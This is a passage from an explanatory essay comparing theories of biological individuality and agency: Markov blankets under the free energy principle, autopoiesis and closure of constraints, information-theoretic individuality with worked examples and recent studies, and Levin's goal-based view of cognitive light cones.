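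A follow-up simulation builds in even more assumptions. In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) simulated 256 "neurons" that had to infer which of two larger groups they belonged to, and whether they were in its interior or its blanket. The groups that formed carried recoverable information about a pattern of stimuli. But the model assumed the groups' separation from the start, because the neurons' prior beliefs included distances. A neuron in one group's interior expected to be two units away from the other group, and a blanket neuron expected to be one unit from its own interior.

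In all these simulations, the parts share one model, and the arrangement that minimizes free energy for each part also minimizes it for the group. The simulations therefore don't cover cases where a part and the whole conflict.

### No privileged boundary

If Markov blankets nest, more than one of them could be the boundary of a mind. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy drew that boundary around the brain, because the brain's internal states lie behind a Markov blanket and can only infer what is beyond it. On his view, the mind begins where the senses deliver their input and mostly ends where the spinal cord passes on instructions for movement.

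Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, reply that the same reasoning applies to every other blanket. A neuron's interior is hidden from the rest of the brain, and an organism's interior from its environment. They conclude that no boundary is privileged and that the relevant one depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Mental arithmetic relies mostly on the brain, walking also relies on the body, and driving a car relies on roads and shared customs. Unlike some philosophers of mind, they do not hold that brain, body and world always matter equally.

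This answers the part of Hohwy's argument that relies on the blanket, because being hidden behind a blanket cannot single out the brain if a neuron is hidden in the same way. It doesn't rule out other reasons for putting the boundary of the mind at the brain. The account also allows a great many minds or parts of minds, since Ramstead and colleagues apply it to everything from organelles to whole species.

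Ramstead and colleagues say that action integrates the levels. When a person's temperature leaves its usual range, cells in the skin respond, hairs may rise, and the nervous system may set off shivering. People also respond in ways shaped by their culture, such as the robes that Bedouins wear against the desert heat. Ramstead and colleagues describe all these responses as lowering a single free energy, the sum of the free energies at every scale. But a falling sum is weak evidence of integration, because the sum can fall even when free energy rises at one level, as long as it falls by more at another.

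Strict nesting may also be too simple a model. *A Matter of Time* (2026) replaces the single blanket around an organism with many blankets around its component processes, such as metabolism, sensing and the assembly of new parts. Some of these blankets lie inside others, but some only partly overlap. For instance, a protein in a bacterium's membrane might help both to take in sugar and to detect it, and so belong to two blankets. Friston's procedure cannot represent such overlap because it puts each state in exactly one particle.

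### Larger blankets without wider agency

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) use nested blankets to describe how agency grows. When cells form a body, the body can pursue goals that no single cell could, while the cells still act for themselves within limits the body sets.

They then caution that nesting is "only one possible statistical description" of how the levels of a living thing depend on one another, and that it does not necessarily imply wider agency. The caution is right because a larger blanket requires so little. Friston's procedure gave the soup two higher levels, but no one showed that either level pursued goals the macromolecules did not. To establish that a larger agent exists, one would have to show that the system acts as a whole, for example by restoring its form after damage.

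A larger agent can also lose the coordination among its parts. Levin, who in his own theory measures an agent by the goals it can pursue, interprets cancer this way. Cancerous cells can still pursue local goals, but they no longer coordinate those goals with the rest of the body. Because a tumour remains inside the body, one could still draw its cells' blankets within the body's.

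## The self-production view: an agent makes the parts that make it

A Markov blanket can exist without anything having made it. In the Gaussian example, no process in the system produced or maintained the boundary variable b. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a theory of life that starts from self-production. They coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, for the way a living system is organised.

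*Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) divides the definition of autopoiesis into two requirements. Self-production requires a network of processes to make components whose interactions regenerate the same network. Self-distinction requires the components to also mark the system off as a unit in the space where the processes happen. A crystal growing in a solution forms by itself, holds together and lasts, but it does not go on producing the processes that formed it, so it is not autopoietic. Maturana and Varela thought autopoiesis was necessary and sufficient for life, but several later writers think it is only necessary.

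Maturana and Varela also distinguished a system's structure from its organisation. The structure is the system's actual components and their relations at a given time. The organisation is the set of relations that makes the system a member of a class, such as living things. A dog's structure changes greatly as it grows from a puppy into an old dog, but its living organisation lasts until it dies. This distinction helps explain how a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes can be the same individual despite having different blankets, since they are stages in one unbroken process of self-production. But such continuity does not fully account for identity, because a dividing cell also continues without a break and becomes two cells.

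### Closure, precariousness and adaptivity

Varela later extended the idea to systems that need not be made of molecules. Such a system has organisational closure, which many writers call operational closure. One process enables another if the second depends at least partly on the first to continue. A set of processes is closed if each one enables at least one other process in the set and depends on at least one other.

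*Between pebbles and organisms* gives an example with five processes. A enables B, B enables C, and C enables A, so these three form a closed network. E also enables A, but nothing in the network enables E, so E lies outside it. D depends on the network but doesn't enable any process in it, so D lies outside too. The network may still need E, just as a cell needs sugar from its surroundings.

The processes must also be precarious, meaning that they would run down without the others that enable them. Not every link is essential, though, because one enabling process can sometimes replace another.

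Read literally, these two conditions are met by a candle flame, because its burning and the supply of wax vapour sustain each other. Some theorists therefore require closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it over the period in question, as a wick channels melted wax or an enzyme speeds up a reaction. This requirement excludes the flame, which does not rebuild its wick the way a cell rebuilds its enzymes.

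Autopoiesis has no degrees, so a cell close to starvation is just as autopoietic as a thriving one. The definition alone therefore does not explain why a cell would act before it was too late. Di Paolo added adaptivity in 2005 to explain this. An adaptive system regulates its own states and its relation to its surroundings to avoid changes that lead towards death. For example, a bacterium is adaptive if it swims towards sugar before it runs out of energy.

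### A minimal cell

Van Es and Kirchhoff reduce a cell to three processes:

| Process | What it does | What it enables |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | makes enzymes and material for the membrane | membrane production |
| Membrane production | keeps the cell's contents together and apart from the surroundings | exchange |
| Exchange | takes in nutrients and expels waste | metabolism, membrane production |

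A cell's metabolism needs enzymes, which decay, so it uses other enzymes to make new ones. It also makes the membrane, which holds the ingredients together so the reactions can continue. The membrane lets only some substances through, so the cell can control what enters and leaves. The nutrients it takes in provide the energy to run the metabolism and repair the membrane. In this simple cell, if metabolism, membrane production or exchange with the surroundings stops, the other two stop as well. The surroundings make exchange possible, but they are not part of the cell because the cell does not produce them.

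The table also shows a weakness in the definition. Membrane production and exchange enable each other, so these two count as a closed network on their own, with metabolism as an outside supplier. Taking the largest set in which every process depends on every other, directly or indirectly, recovers the whole cell but includes too much elsewhere. Animals breathe oxygen that plants release, and plants use carbon dioxide that animals release, so the largest set might cover much of the living world. Closure therefore needs a rule about which dependencies count, much as Simon's method needed a threshold for weak links.

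### A boundary the system makes

On the self-production view, a cell's membrane is one of the things its network of processes makes and depends on. Di Paolo and colleagues stress that the membrane is therefore part of the network rather than its edge. Other things also keep a cell distinct. Many bacteria, for example, have an immune system, CRISPR-Cas, that works inside the cell against invading viruses. Finding a living thing's boundary means tracing which processes sustain one another, and that boundary need not match any visible surface.

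A self-produced boundary can exist where a statistical one fails. Ionising radiation can damage a cell's DNA without first acting on the membrane. If the membrane is treated as the Markov blanket, the outside has influenced the inside directly, but the cell may still repair the damage and go on producing itself.

Closure also gives a clearer answer about the water boatman. The insect holds its air bubbles in place and they keep it alive, so they belong to its network. The oxygen dissolved in the pond is outside the network because the insect does nothing to maintain the supply. By the same test, the harvester ants' nest belongs to the colony if the ants keep it in repair.

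### From cells to societies

Closure can hold at several levels at once. The enzymes within a cell form their own closed network, since each needs others to produce it. At the level of the body, theorists disagree about how much closure to require. *A Matter of Time*, a theory of agency that Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson published in June 2026, describes one such dispute. Arnellos and Moreno hold that a multicellular agent needs a regulatory centre. Newman and colleagues reply that this requirement might exclude placozoans, tiny flat animals that coordinate their behaviour without a nervous system.

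Organisms qualify more readily than societies because their parts depend more on the whole. A body produces and feeds its cells, and most of them die soon after leaving it. The harvester colony comes fairly close, since its workers feed the queen, without whom the colony cannot last, and raise the brood that will replace them. But each worker also makes its own enzymes and membranes, so it is a self-producing system too.

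A human society can have closure in some of its activities without being a living thing. Farming, transport and schooling may sustain one another and so form a closed network, but this network does not build its members' bodies, and a person can outlive a state or move to another one. People also belong to several groups at once, which makes self-distinction harder to establish.

### Stones and pendulums

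If a blanket were enough for autonomy, the two pendulum clocks that Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss would be autonomous. The movable beam from which both clocks hang is a blanket between them, but neither clock makes the beam or repairs its own parts.

Pebbles raise the same problem. Van Es and Kirchhoff list four processes that matter to a pebble on a beach: the flow of water, the presence of other stones, the transport of the pebble and its abrasion. Flowing water moves the pebble, and movement wears it down, but abrasion does not keep the water flowing or the pebble moving. The processes form no loop, so the pebble has no organisational closure. Including the chemical bonds that hold the pebble together, and not just the processes that wear it away, would not make it precarious, because the bonds need no upkeep.

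Friston has tried to separate inert things from active ones by their "information length", which is roughly how wide a range of states they pass through. A pebble scores low. Van Es and Kirchhoff reply that a shingle beach also keeps its form while thousands of different stones respond to waves and heat. A large enough beach might score as high as a bacterium. The measure therefore gives a difference of degree, and any threshold based on it could misclassify a large lifeless system as active.

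### Does adaptive active inference fill the gap?

Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that a blanket alone does not make a system autonomous. Their "adaptive" active inference requires a system to model the consequences of its possible actions and to choose among those actions. They suggest that pendulums with this ability would jump from beam to beam, looking for tiny movements that revealed other pendulums. An animal that cannot swim keeps away from a riverbank because its model includes what would happen if it fell in.

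Having a blanket is not enough to meet this further condition. The clocks and the animal both have blankets, but they differ in how they select what to do. A system can also meet the condition without producing itself. A guided missile can predict where its target will be and steer accordingly, but it makes none of its own parts.

Kirchhoff and colleagues seem to think that having a Markov blanket is enough for self-production. They treat the blanket as a statistical version of organisational closure, and write that any system with one will embody "recurrent processes of autopoietic self-generation". But the pendulums in their own paper have a blanket and do not make their own parts.

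They also say that adaptive systems ultimately aim for a world so predictable that they could behave like the pendulums. Their example is the sea squirt, which "eats its own brain" after attaching itself to a suitable spot. If a system is autonomous because it can choose among futures, the sea squirt loses much of its autonomy when it settles. On the self-production view it loses none, because it keeps making its own tissues.

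Kirchhoff later changed his position. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, he and van Es define autonomy by closure and precariousness, and call the ability to change one's coupling to the environment a contingent feature of it. They then try to express closure and precariousness in terms of blankets. Each process gets its own blanket, and one process enables another when its active states largely determine the other's sensory states.

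The translation only partly works, as van Es and Kirchhoff acknowledge. One process can strongly influence another by disrupting it rather than supporting it. The model can also make networks too precarious. When a process stops, those that depend on it receive very surprising input, which in the model means that they are likely to stop too, and the failure spreads through the whole network. That is right for the three-process cell, but many real networks survive the loss of one process because another does the same job. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the free energy principle can capture "a limited version of autonomy".

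### Structure, organisation and history

Di Paolo and colleagues think that attempts to merge the two theories tend to confuse structure with organisation. Palacios and colleagues, for example, call a subsystem autopoietic because its internal and active states maintain its probability distribution. A distribution describes which values the variables take and how often, so it belongs to the structure. It doesn't show whether the system's processes produce one another. Di Paolo and colleagues add that the mathematics doesn't require anything to regenerate once the system has reached steady state.

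Defenders of the free energy principle can answer that a steady state away from equilibrium does require a continuing exchange with the environment. Van Es and Kirchhoff say precariousness requires this of the network as a whole. But a flame also needs a continuing supply of fuel, so the answer accounts for precariousness without self-production.

The other main objection is that a steady state leaves no room for historical change. Di Paolo and colleagues take the enactive approach, a theory of mind that grew out of autopoiesis and treats living things as historical. By this they mean that a living thing changes its variables and the laws that govern them, as well as its state. An infant who learns to walk, for instance, starts using its muscles in patterns that did not exist when it crawled. But at steady state, the probabilities of all the states are fixed. Di Paolo and colleagues conclude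 that even adaptivity is incompatible with a steady state, because an adaptive act changes the parameters of the system's motion.

That conclusion is too strong, because a parameter that changes can often be treated as another variable. In the Gaussian example, the strength of b's pull on m could rise and fall according to a fixed rule, and the enlarged system could still settle into a steady state. A bacterium's switching between swimming and tumbling could be modelled this way. The objection is stronger when nobody could have listed the new variables in advance, as when a species evolves a new sense organ or a person takes up a newly invented activity.

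Di Paolo and colleagues consider two replies. The first treats a whole life as a single long steady state in which the organism moves between smaller regimes, much as Clark suggested for insects like the caterpillar. But these moves would have to follow a fixed statistical pattern, which would make every activity routine and rule out learning a new one, such as driving. The second reply assumes a steady state only within each regime and allows new regimes to appear. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't explain what happens during the transitions, which are mostly what the enactive approach is about.

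The path version of the free energy principle, which appeared in the same year as this critique, partly addresses it. That version does not assume a steady state, so changing probabilities are no longer a problem, but it still does not cover a system whose laws of motion change. Di Paolo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that no future version could.

### Boundaries that organisms destroy and rebuild

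The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects in her commentary *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) that living systems differ from machines because they continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries and other components. An oat cell stimulated by the growth hormone auxin, for example, recycles its whole membrane about every three hours. Nave writes that organisms do not have stable blankets, though such blankets may exist somewhere in the world or only in models.

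Nave's thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), traces the problem to defining an organism by a stable set of variables and relations. Her book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), develops the criticism by arguing against the idea that a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive. According to The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, she finds more promise in the closure of constraints.

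Proponents of the free energy principle can reply that a blanket only has to hold for a while, or that its components may change. Friston has also suggested that the set of states typical of a system might change over time, although van Es and Kirchhoff doubt that this covers a change as sudden as metamorphosis.

Another reply is that a cell can replace a membrane's molecules without replacing the variables that describe it. The membrane's voltage and its permeability to sugar can stay within their usual ranges while every lipid in it changes. A blanket could consist of such variables, so this reply largely answers Nave's objection as it applies to ordinary turnover. But it does not explain why the membrane persists, which requires knowing how the cell rebuilds it.

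### Closure first, blankets afterwards

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson identify a living system by its closure of constraints, and treat blankets and active inference as descriptions that one may derive afterwards. They emphasise time because constraints act, decay and are replaced at different rates. For example, an enzyme may speed up a reaction in a fraction of a second but last for hours before the cell has to replace it.

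Their derivation begins with a diagram of which processes produce or maintain which others. They give each process a time lag and represent the diagram as a network of probabilistic dependencies that can change with the system's history. Each process in this network has a Markov blanket, defined as in Pearl's graphs. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that the probabilistic network is just one of the admissible versions of the original diagram and does not follow from it by mathematics alone. A blanket found this way has biological meaning only if it matches something the organism uses to sense or act.

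Closure gives a system autonomy but does not yet make it an agent. The theory distinguishes four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | regenerates the constraints it depends on |
| Goal-directedness | steers towards states that keep it viable |
| Agency | uses anticipation that it maintains itself to change how it deals with its surroundings |
| Open-endedness | changes which variables, actions and norms matter to it |

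López-Díaz and Gershenson do not regard these as stages that every system goes through in order. A machine can pursue a goal set by its designer without being autonomous. A virus on its own is not autonomous either, because it relies on a host to regenerate most of what it needs.

They also propose ways to test for closure. An experimenter would disable a part that the system seems to depend on and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around the loss. One of their measures, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns the parts that turn signals into useful responses, such as receptors. It is the share of these parts, weighted by importance, that the system makes or maintains itself and that prove to matter when disturbed. If a cell relies on three such parts, weighted 3, 2 and 1, and an experimenter supplies the last, the index is (3 + 2)/6, or about 0.83.

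These are still proposals, and López-Díaz and Gershenson offer predictions but not the measurements that are needed. They expect synthetic vesicles, which can grow and reproduce without being alive, to score low on the index. They say that if such vesicles scored as strongly agentive on the full set of measures, the measures would be too permissive.

The tests still depend on the judgement of the researcher, who must first declare a candidate boundary and a timescale. But the results can then weaken the case for closure at that boundary, if a part inside it fails to return after damage or returns only because something outside supplies it.

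## The information view: an individual carries its own past into its future

To test for closure, a researcher has to know which processes produce which others. Applying the information theory of individuality requires only a record of how some quantities changed over time, such as chemical concentrations or the numbers of each type of cell. Krakauer and colleagues divide these quantities into a candidate system and its environment, then calculate how well the system's past predicts its future. They can repeat this for other divisions. A group of variables counts as an individual to the extent that it carries information about itself forward in time.

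The method is meant to work even for visitors to an unfamiliar planet who do not know what its living things are made of. It does not look for membranes, which may be only one way of holding a system together. It also does not require replication, since most worker ants in many species never reproduce and yet the colony lasts and adapts. Individuality can occur at any level, from molecules to cultures, and one individual can contain others. It also comes in degrees. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, the physical biologist Chris Kempes suggests asking how much individuality a virus has, instead of whether it is an individual.

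### Two ways to divide the credit

Write S for the system's present state, E for the environment's, and S′ for the system's next state. S and E together carry a certain amount of information about S′. The chain rule, a standard identity of information theory, splits this total in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The upper line credits the system with everything that its own state predicts, and leaves the environment only what is new. The lower line credits the environment first. Krakauer and colleagues use three of the four terms to define three forms of individuality:

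| Form | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal | A* = I(S′; S) | what the system's state predicts on its own |
| Colonial | A = I(S′; S \| E) | what the system's state adds once one knows the environment |
| Environmentally determined, or driven | nC = I(S′; E \| S) | what the environment adds once one knows the system's state |

In Quanta Magazine, mammals and birds illustrate the organismal form, ant colonies and spiderwebs the colonial form, and tornadoes the driven form.

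A* and A differ because some predictive information is shared, meaning that either the system (S) or the environment (E) would supply it alone, and some is synergistic, meaning that it requires both. A* includes the shared information and A includes the synergistic information, so A* − A is the shared amount minus the synergistic amount. Information theorists disagree about how to measure the two amounts separately, but their difference does not depend on which measure is used.

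### Four lamps

The smallest examples have one bit for the system and one for the environment. In one such example, the system is a lamp that is on or off in each minute, and the environment is a button that someone is equally likely to press or not, whether the lamp is on or off.

Suppose the lamp ignores the button and keeps its state, except that a fault flips it 10% of the time. If we know its present state, our uncertainty about the next one is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. If we didn't, it would be a full bit, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits forward and the button adds no information.

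Now suppose the lamp is on in the next minute if and only if someone presses the button in this one. The button alone then determines whether the lamp is on, and the lamp carries none of its own past forward.

In the third case, each press switches the lamp from on to off or from off to on. The next state is the exclusive-or of the lamp's current state and the button, so the lamp will be on if it is on now or someone presses the button, but not both. Knowing only one of these leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off next, while knowing both determines the result. The lamp's current state therefore carries no information about its next state alone, but one bit once the button is known.

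A fourth lamp shows what can go wrong. Like the second, it copies the button, but the button now stays the same 90% of the time, so the lamp's present state matches its next state 90% of the time.

| The lamp's rule | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its state, with 10% error | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Copies a random button | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches at each press | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies a button that rarely changes | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |

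The lamp that copies a slow button has the same organismal score as the lamp that keeps its own state. Krakauer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they simulated two interacting on-off units. When the environment had a memory, a system that merely followed it scored high on A* and low on A, which they interpreted as the system adapting to its environment. That interpretation seems generous, because a weathervane would score the same way. Its current direction predicts its direction a minute later, since the wind usually stays steady. One has to compare A* with A to see that the weathervane itself contributes nothing to that prediction.

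The colonial measure has the opposite weakness, since it gives a lamp with a push-button the highest score possible for one bit, even though the lamp is not a colony. Maxwell Ramstead, a proponent of the free energy principle, raised a broader objection of this kind when he told Quanta Magazine that the information view needs something to distinguish living things from hurricanes. He proposed adding an account of how an individual maintains its own boundary. The objection is fair, but the free energy principle also covers stones and pendulums unless one adds further conditions.

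The mathematics does not determine the names of the three forms either. In a 2014 version of the theory, Krakauer and colleagues expected single organisms to score high on A, but by 2020 A had become the measure for colonies. They also first took a high nC as a sign that the chosen unit was wrong and was really a collection of poorly integrated parts, but by 2020 it marked a form of individuality. The three numbers describe where a prediction comes from, and calling any of them individuality is a further interpretation.

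### Where to stop

To find a boundary, one can start with a few variables, add another and check whether the score goes up. But A* and A never fall when the system grows. Two unrelated lamps in different cities, each keeping its own state, carry 1.06 bits together. Taken literally, the best individual would be everything. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that a precise boundary requires a penalty for size, but they do not supply one.

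The simplest penalty is to divide the score by the number of variables. The two unrelated lamps then average 0.53 bits, the same as one lamp, so grouping them gains nothing. But if the two lamps are wired to always be in the same state, they carry only 0.53 bits together, or 0.27 each, which is less than either lamp would score alone. Dividing by size favours groups whose parts supply different pieces of a prediction over groups whose parts act in unison.

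There are also too many divisions to try. Each variable can go in the system or in the environment, so n variables allow 2ⁿ divisions, more than a billion for 30 variables. When the theory appeared in 2020, its creators told Quanta Magazine that they were nowhere near having useful algorithms. Researchers who have applied it since have either sampled the possible divisions or decided beforehand what counts as the system.

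### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) took the sampling approach in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*. They used the Tangled Nature model, a simulation in which each species has a genome of ten binary digits, giving 1,024 possible species. About a quarter of the possible interactions between species exist, and each helps or harms by a random amount. An organism is more likely to reproduce when the species around it help it, and less likely when the ecosystem is crowded. Each digit of an offspring's genome can mutate, and a mutant belongs to a different species from its parent. The ecosystem typically keeps a stable set of species until a disruptive mutant appears, and then reorganises into another stable set.

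Rajpal and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times for each mutation rate. They calculated A* for the populations of groups of up to 15 species and divided it by the number of species in the group. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. The highest-scoring groups had five or six species until the mutation rate reached 0.03, and three at 0.04. At 0.042, where the ecosystem spent about as long reorganising as in stable periods, single species scored highest. Beyond about 0.05, no stable populations remained.

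The number of predators next year depends on how much prey there is now, so the two populations together allow a better forecast than each does separately. Rajpal and colleagues found lopsided interactions like this in the groups that scored well. When they made all the interactions equally strong, the advantage disappeared for groups of more than two. This control is the most convincing part of the work because it ties the result to how the species interact, not just to the number of variables.

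They also argue that selection for persistence must be acting on groups. The scores alone can't establish this, since they measure how predictable a group is, not whether being in a predictable group helped any species survive. The scores are also averages over many overlapping groups, so they give a typical size for a self-predicting group but don't identify the boundaries of any particular one. The model reproduces some patterns in the fossil record, but no one has yet repeated the analysis on a real ecosystem.

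### Swimming cells

Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, studied living *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs. They put one cell in a chamber 0.8 millimetres wide and filmed it and its descendants at ten frames a second until there were eight cells. Seven such families gave them 105 cells. For each cell they calculated A* − A, using half the square of the cell's speed as the system and the average of that quantity over the other cells in the chamber as the environment.

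They called a cell "coupled" if its movements were correlated with those of its siblings and A* − A was clearly positive, meaning that the siblings' movements and the cell's own past partly predict the same thing. They called a cell "information-closed" if its movements were correlated with its siblings' but A* − A was no higher than expected by chance. Ikegami and colleagues regard such a cell as self-determined, though still part of its community. They called a cell with no detectable correlation "independent".

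| Part of the cell's life | Coupled | Information-closed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
| Late | 75% | 13% | 10% |

A few cells fitted none of the three descriptions. The 27% figure covers the middle of life for 98 cells, all except the seven founders. It therefore includes cells from the two-cell and four-cell stages, although in their discussion Ikegami and colleagues link it to the eight-cell stage.

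They conclude that the community comes first and produces individuals. As further evidence, they report that information-closed cells moved less like their mothers than coupled cells did. The divergence between mother and daughter averaged 0.276 for information-closed cells and 0.173 for coupled ones, on a scale where 0 means identical patterns of movement. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041), although a test across all three groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.051).

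The early coupling may have a simpler cause. *Tetrahymena* cells swim slowly just after they divide, and those in a chamber divide at about the same time, so their speeds would rise together even if the cells had no effect on one another. Ikegami and colleagues left the early and late periods out of their comparison of mothers and daughters because of this problem, but the 97% comes from the early period. Comparing each cell with cells of the same age in a different chamber would help to separate shared timing from real influence.

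In the middle period, a cell's own past supplied an average of 0.94 bits about its next movement, and its siblings supplied 0.05. All 98 cells were easier to predict from their own past than from their siblings. Coupled and information-closed cells differ by a few hundredths of a bit, and a cell could also be classed as closed because the effect was too small to detect. The experiment shows that cells share less information with their siblings in the middle of their lives, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the community made them individuals.

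### Variables, time steps and starting conditions

Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of time step is critical, because regularities may be invisible over very short or very long intervals. The lamp that keeps its state carries 0.53 bits forward over one minute but only about 0.008 bits over ten minutes, because the faults accumulate. When Ikegami and colleagues averaged the *Tetrahymena* speeds over blocks of ten frames, the mean of A* − A in the middle period rose from about 0.03 to 0.12 bits. It was still much lower than in the early period, so the overall pattern held, but the number of cells that count as closed could well change.

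The scores also depend on which variables someone measures. As Krakauer told the Santa Fe Institute, where he works, "what we find depends on what the observer is capable of seeing." Algorithms for finding Markov blankets in data have the same limitation.

The information an individual carries forward also depends on the states the system happens to pass through. Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, tested this on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. They ran rows of ten cells for 200 steps from every possible starting pattern. Under some rules, the information a cell carried forward varied widely with the starting pattern.

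Yang and colleagues propose making every combination of system and environment equally likely, then measuring only the synergy between the two. This synergy is one bit for the lamp that switches at each press and zero for the other three. Setting the states this way also shows that the lamp that copies a slow button does not affect its own next state. When the lamp and the button are set independently, the lamp's state no longer predicts its next state, and its A* drops from 0.53 to 0. The method requires knowing the system's rules or learning them from data. It also gives full weight to situations that never arise, so for an ant colony, a morning with every ant outside in a flood would count as much as an ordinary one.

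### Individuals that move or replace their parts

The theory compares the same variables from one moment to the next, which is a problem when an individual moves or replaces its parts. A glider, for example, is a pattern that travels across the grid of a cellular automaton, so it occupies different cells at different times. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) deals with this by picking out patterns that can pass from one variable to another. For an ant colony, an easier solution is to measure something like the number of foragers, a variable that outlasts any particular ant. But choosing that variable requires already knowing that the colony is the individual to follow.

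Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, follows individuals through such changes in deterministic systems. He looks for a chain of regions where each region's contents nearly determine the next region's, and where a change to an early region would still show up in later ones. In his example, the ship of Theseus, someone replaces a ship's planks one at a time and later reassembles the old planks into a second ship. Before the replacement starts, a change to any part of the ship carries through to both later ships, so there is only one individual. Afterwards, a change to the old planks affects only the reassembled ship and a change to the repaired hull affects only the repaired ship, so the individual has split into two, neither with a better claim to be the original.

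This approach handles division and the replacement of parts, which the 2020 theory does not, but it is still far from being usable on organisms. It relies on the length of the shortest program that could produce a given pattern, which no algorithm can calculate in general. Doubrovinski has worked out the approach in detail only for a simple cellular automaton that copies every pattern.

### Lasting without changing

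A system can't carry forward more information than its states contain. If its state never varies, its entropy is zero, so A* and A are also zero, however long the system lasts. A lamp that is on 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so it scores at most 0.08 even if it works perfectly.

This may be the right answer for a rock, but the same limit applies to anything that an organism keeps steady. A person's temperature stays within about a degree of normal, while a stone on a beach warms and cools by many degrees, slowly enough for each hour's temperature to predict the next. The stone therefore has the higher organismal score when temperature is the only measure. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Krakauer and colleagues that living things differ from other physical systems in monitoring their internal states and correcting deviations.

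They could reply that the body holds its temperature steady by varying other things, such as sweating and blood flow, which a fuller set of variables would include. This reply works well for an active animal but less well for a dormant seed, which may change very little for years and then grow into a plant.

The score also depends on which set of runs is used to estimate the probabilities. Rajpal and colleagues estimated theirs across thousands of runs of the model at the same generation. A population that never changed within a run could still score well if it settled at different sizes in different runs, because its current size would then predict its later size. Likewise, a seed that scores zero when studied alone might score highly when studied as one of many different seeds.

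Doubrovinski's method needs only one history, so an unchanging object can qualify if changes made to it would last. A scratch on a rock would pass this test, but a cut that heals completely would not, because the healed skin doesn't show where the cut was. Organisms survive partly by removing the effects of disturbances, and a measure of how much information a system retains does not count this in their favor.

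## The goal-based view: an agent is as large as the goals it can pursue

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, puts the correction of disturbances at the centre of his theory. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) defines an individual by the goals it can work towards. Levin uses "goal" as engineers do, to mean a set point that a system compares with its present state and acts to get closer to. A thermostat does this without being aware of anything. The individual consists of all the parts involved in this process, and it is as large as the largest goal it can pursue. A person's steady temperature is a clear case of a goal in this sense, although it scores poorly as information carried forward.

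Levin calls the reach of a system's goals its cognitive light cone. The cone extends to the most distant events, in space and time, that the system can measure and try to affect. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything it could influence and everything that could have influenced it. Levin's cone is much smaller because it excludes effects the system isn't trying to produce. Photosynthetic bacteria once filled the atmosphere with oxygen, but no bacterium was regulating the oxygen level, so the atmosphere lay outside their cones.

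Pezzulo and Levin compare the goals of a bacterium, a tissue and a person. A bacterium follows the local concentration of sugar, and the goals of a single cell span micrometres and minutes. The cells of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, together maintain the shape of a leg, which is far larger than any of them, and rebuild the leg if the animal loses it. A person can store sugar to bake a cake, but can also work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond the person's life.

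The claim about tissues is the least familiar of the three, but experiments on amphibians give it some support. If experimenters graft a salamander's tail onto its flank, the tail slowly turns into a limb. The cells at its tip become fingers even though they are undamaged and only their position in the body is wrong. In newts, a kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells around its circumference. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them form the tubule, and a very large cell bends around on itself to form one alone. The result is the same tubule, formed by a different mechanism. Pezzulo and Levin treat this ability to reach the same goal by different means as the mark of intelligence, a definition they credit to William James.

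### How cells join into a larger self

Many animal cells have gap junctions, channels that connect the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next. Ions and small molecules pass through them, so connected cells share chemical signals and affect the voltage across each other's membranes. A cell on its own can detect only what happens at its surface, while a connected cell also responds to events elsewhere in the network. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* compares this connection to a regulated fusion of the cells.

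Levin thinks this sharing turns many small selves into a larger one. If one cell is under stress, its neighbours receive some of the same signals, and relieving its stress relieves theirs. They can therefore help it without a separate mechanism for altruism. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, calls the electrical networks "cognitive glue".

A group of cells can correct an error that no single cell can detect. Suppose each cell in a tissue makes one unit of a substance per hour, gap junctions spread it evenly, and it drains away at one edge at an hourly rate of ten times its concentration. With N cells, the concentration settles at N/10. If the cells divide whenever the concentration is below 10, the tissue grows to 100 cells and stops. If an injury then removes 40 cells, the concentration falls to 6, and the rest divide until there are 100 again. The number 100 follows from the drain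 and the threshold, so no cell needs to store it or count the others.

Levin expects selective sharing to work best, because cells that share too little remain separate and cells that share too much form a uniform tissue without distinct parts. He also borrows from the free energy principle to suggest why cells first joined together. On this hypothesis, cells seek information to avoid surprise, and the least surprising neighbour is a copy of oneself. Although the hypothesis concerns the distant past, Levin draws a testable prediction from it, which is that giving a single-celled organism the right channels and gap junctions should make it form something like a body.

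### Flatworms with two heads

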